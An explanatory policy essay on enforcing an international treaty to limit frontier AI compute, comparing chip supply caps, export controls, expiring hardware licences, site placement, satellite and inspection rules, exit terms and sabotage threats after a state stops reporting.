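Cutting off a participant's chip supply punishes it and limits the growth of its stock, but doesn't disable the chips already installed, which may be enough for a violation. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is therefore meant to limit the stock in advance, by letting the Executive Council cap the world's annual chip production. However, a cap also weakens the threat of a cut-off, because a participant that loses its supply falls behind more slowly when nobody else's stock is growing quickly.

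The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Chips last a few years, but a state could join, build up its own factories and then leave with a supply that lasts much longer. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling machines would require the Council's consensus, based partly on the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

Under shared export controls, members could ship listed goods only with an international licence. Scher and Thiergart think it looks difficult to make such an agreement robust if a country later decides to break it. Their doubt applies most strongly to a country that supplies the goods. If a buyer suspends its reports, the suppliers can refuse to sell to it, but if a supplier's government decides to keep an ally stocked, the others can only put pressure on that government.

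However, no single supplier can make a complete AI chip. TSMC needs memory from other companies and machines from the Netherlands, so several governments would have to break the agreement together to keep up a large supply for long. China is again the main exception because it has its own chip industry.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

A licence could make installed chips depend on outside approval too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic keys that each unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), propose that a central authority issue the renewals, so that it could pause AI development by withholding them.

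An expiring licence has an advantage over an ordinary off-switch because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. An owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a renewal. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The MIRI draft mentions another option, in which the United States and China install "killswitches" in each other's clusters. These would be easier to defeat than expiring licences if they needed a signal from outside.

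Each chip's allowance has to be small enough that a site cannot finish a prohibited run on the licences it already holds. For a site with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the allowance must be below 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per chip, which a chip uses up in about seven hours at the speed assumed earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same chip could work for 29 days. Short licences leave less room for a violation, but a technical fault at the licensing authority could then stop ordinary services within hours.

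*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Scher and Thiergart want safeguards to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long, and this scheme is right at that threshold. At 1 per cent, 100,000 H100s do the work of 1,000. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take eight years, but one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take only 29 days. If the limit on training compute is low and the site is large, the chips have to stop altogether.

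*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies politics as the main obstacle, because many states will refuse to give anyone else the power to disable their chips. Baker and colleagues are also wary of verification tools that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. The voting rule would determine who holds the power. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres. If one approval were enough, each could renew its own licences and the system would not constrain either of them. If three of five members had to approve, a participant and one ally could not keep the participant's chips running by themselves, and two hostile states could not shut them down. The two governments would still have to agree on the other three members.

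The lock could also be defeated. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips would probably not withstand attacks by the most capable states, and a manufacturer might build in a secret way around the lock. One remedy is an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. A suspension gives the owner the best conditions for an attack, since its engineers can experiment on thousands of chips with no inspector in the building. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected the development of robust mechanisms to take another two to five years, and thought engineers could retrofit chips that were already tracked in one to two years. Undeclared chips would not get the lock.

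Licences may also encourage a state to make its own chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted chips, but reply that this would give others time to react. They also discuss chips with the agreed rules built in, which would keep enforcing those rules after an agreement broke down and could prevent a sudden race to do everything it had prohibited. Built-in rules take away less sovereignty than a licence because they apply equally to everyone and no authority has to keep approving each owner.

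### Few, visible or jointly held sites

If the chips keep working after a suspension, their location matters more. Under the MIRI draft, declared facilities would have to be easy for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. If there were too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order a state to merge them. After a suspension, outsiders would have only the addresses and overhead views of the larger buildings.

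A site in another country would offer much more protection. Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The owner would use the chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do. If it stopped reporting, the host's inspectors could stay in the building and the host could cut the connection the same day. The parties could also staff a site jointly, so neither could remove chips without the other noticing. But the owner would have to trust the host not to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute, and few governments would put their military computing abroad.

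Declared sites on a state's own territory raise the fear that Iran expressed about its uranium, that a list for inspectors can serve as a list of targets. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, warns that monitoring a data centre could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. An attacker could use that information to choose which sites to hit first.

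A register would add little to what satellites and public records already reveal about the largest data centres, but it would add much more about small and military sites. Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from everything else the monitors might learn, and letting the inspected party audit what the monitors collect and keep. This could protect details about the work, but inspectors would still need to know where the buildings are. The MIRI draft would let sensitive facilities rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. That makes the register easier to accept, but if the automated checks stopped too, outsiders would know less about these sites, which worry them most, than about any others.

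### Protected satellites and automatic inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use treaty data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to argue that a promise not to obstruct satellites would be new and useful in a multilateral AI treaty. Article X of the MIRI draft already includes such a promise, in language borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It would forbid members from interfering with one another's satellites or using deliberate concealment to defeat them.

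Under this rule, hiding a data centre's cooling units beneath a false roof would be a breach, whatever the chips inside were being used for. But the rule can't prevent concealment, and a participant that has stopped reporting because it fears an attack will probably want to hide its buildings too, so a false roof would then be weak evidence of cheating. The rule would also end with the treaty, as New START's did, unless governments put it in a separate agreement.

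Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want to change how inspections start, because states rarely accuse a suspect backed by a great power. Their proposed network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, as well as readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

Part of this network would keep working during a suspension, because export and cloud data can come from abroad. A participant could withhold its own grid data and readings, but the rules could treat a missing feed as an anomaly that triggers an inspection. The participant would still have to let the inspectors in. If it didn't, other governments would at least have a clear refusal on a known date, without first having to agree that an inspection was justified.

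False alarms could discredit the system. If it checks 100 sites in a country every week, it carries out 5,200 tests a year. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would send inspectors to innocent sites 52 times a year, while the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country per year. Reducing the false alarms to about five a year would require a rate of about 0.1 per cent, but making the alarm less sensitive to achieve this would miss more real violations. Daley says technical evidence alone cannot settle how much risk of a missed violation is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. Daley proposes that experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions harden.

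### Missed reports, notice and duties after exit

An automatic alarm has little effect if governments then spend months debating what to do. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, having already settled what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. These would escalate in steps, for example from extra inspections to a loss of access to each other's markets. Daley writes that detecting a prohibited run after it ends provides "information, not a warning", so the consequences would have to come while the run is still under way.

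The same approach could apply to a missed report. Suppliers might pause deliveries after 36 hours, the time the MIRI draft allows for acknowledging a concern. After five days, the draft's deadline for an explanation, the licensing authority might stop renewing licences. Nobody would have to prove cheating or win a vote first. Such a timetable could punish an honest participant whose reporting system had failed or been attacked, so it would need a short grace period for the participant to offer other evidence. It would also depend on suppliers and licensing authorities taking steps that their own governments might dislike at the time.

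Proposals differ on how much notice a state should give before leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. Finke chose four months because members need to be free to respond before that country catches up, and the fastest construction of such a site so far took around that long. With a 12-month notice period, a member could remain bound for eight months after the data centre was finished.

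Unlike Finke's notice period, which protects the state that wants to leave, the one in the MIRI draft protects the states that stay. It can do so only if monitoring continues until the period ends. If the departing state had already shut out the inspectors, even 12 months' notice would do little for the remaining states, because 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in less than ten months.

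Scher and colleagues admit that the MIRI draft's duties on a departing state, such as giving up or disabling its large clusters, go beyond the precedents they found. Finke warns that a state with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to violate an agreement, especially if the others cannot switch off its chips. States might more easily accept a narrower duty, under which sellers require buyers to keep accepting checks on the chips they buy, whatever happens to the buyer's membership. Some older nuclear agreements work this way. But without a working licence lock, a seller could enforce this duty only by refusing future sales.

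Finke would also limit the restrictions to a fixed period, so members could expect relief without breaking the rules. During that period, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe AI development. A participant that expects the rules to loosen has less reason to suspend its reports in the meantime, although developers might use the wait to prepare for a race.

### Sabotage as a backstop

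Some strategists would rely on a threat that needs no cooperation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state trying to dominate AI must already expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could learn about a project through hacking or from insiders, and could damage it during the long construction phase or threaten other things the state values. Fear of these responses would hold every state back without lengthy treaty negotiations.

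Rivals can still threaten sabotage after a participant sends inspectors home, but sabotage becomes much harder to use well. Saboteurs need to know which building matters and how far the work has progressed, and a suspension cuts off that information. A rival might therefore attack an innocent participant because of a missing report. Fear of sabotage also gives participants a reason to stop reporting. And an attack may destroy equipment without restoring any knowledge of the inventory, as the strikes on Iran showed.

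*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always have missed the message, which could lead to escalation and possibly nuclear war. The paper concedes that an open race would also raise this risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether governments could set red lines that they can monitor, whether leaders would carry out the threat, and whether sabotage would work more than once. Security at AI projects would also have to keep terrorists from stealing the models while still letting rival states see the work and disrupt it.

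To contain the danger, the MIRI draft would require a state that used force to name its targets publicly, state the conditions under which it would stop, and submit to a review by the Executive Council. These rules might make a limited attack easier to recognise as limited. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against its own attack.

### How the designs compare

The scores below assume the participant is a state that imports most of its chips. Supplier reports, supply control and licences would score lower for a state with a large domestic chip industry.

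| Design | What survives a suspension | What members must install beforehand | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and cloud reports | Medium: a ceiling on the total, but not location or use at home | Reporting duties and serial-number records | Suppliers, cloud firms and their governments |
| Control of new supply | Medium: growth slows, but existing chips keep working | Production tracking and shared export rules | The few governments that host the suppliers |
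| Licence renewal | High if the lock holds: chips stop or slow down | Secure chips and a licensing authority | Chipmakers, buyers and the participant |
| Few declared sites at home | Low: known addresses and a view from outside | Consolidated sites and a verified count | The participant |
| Sites in third countries | High: the host keeps access and can cut off use | Data centres abroad and agreements with hosts | The participant and the hosts |
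| Protected satellites | Low to medium: a view of large sites, with a legal ban on hiding them | Satellites and a treaty clause | All members |
| Data-triggered inspections | Low to medium: alarms from foreign data, but no entry | Data feeds and tested alarm thresholds | All members, and the participant again at the gate |
| Agreed steps after a missed report | Medium: penalties start without a vote | A timetable and the national laws to apply it | All members, including any patron |
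| Long notice and duties after exit | Low: a legal claim that others must enforce | Treaty clauses and conditions of sale | All members |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium: the ability to do damage, with less knowledge of where to aim | Intelligence sources and means of attack | Only the state making the threat |
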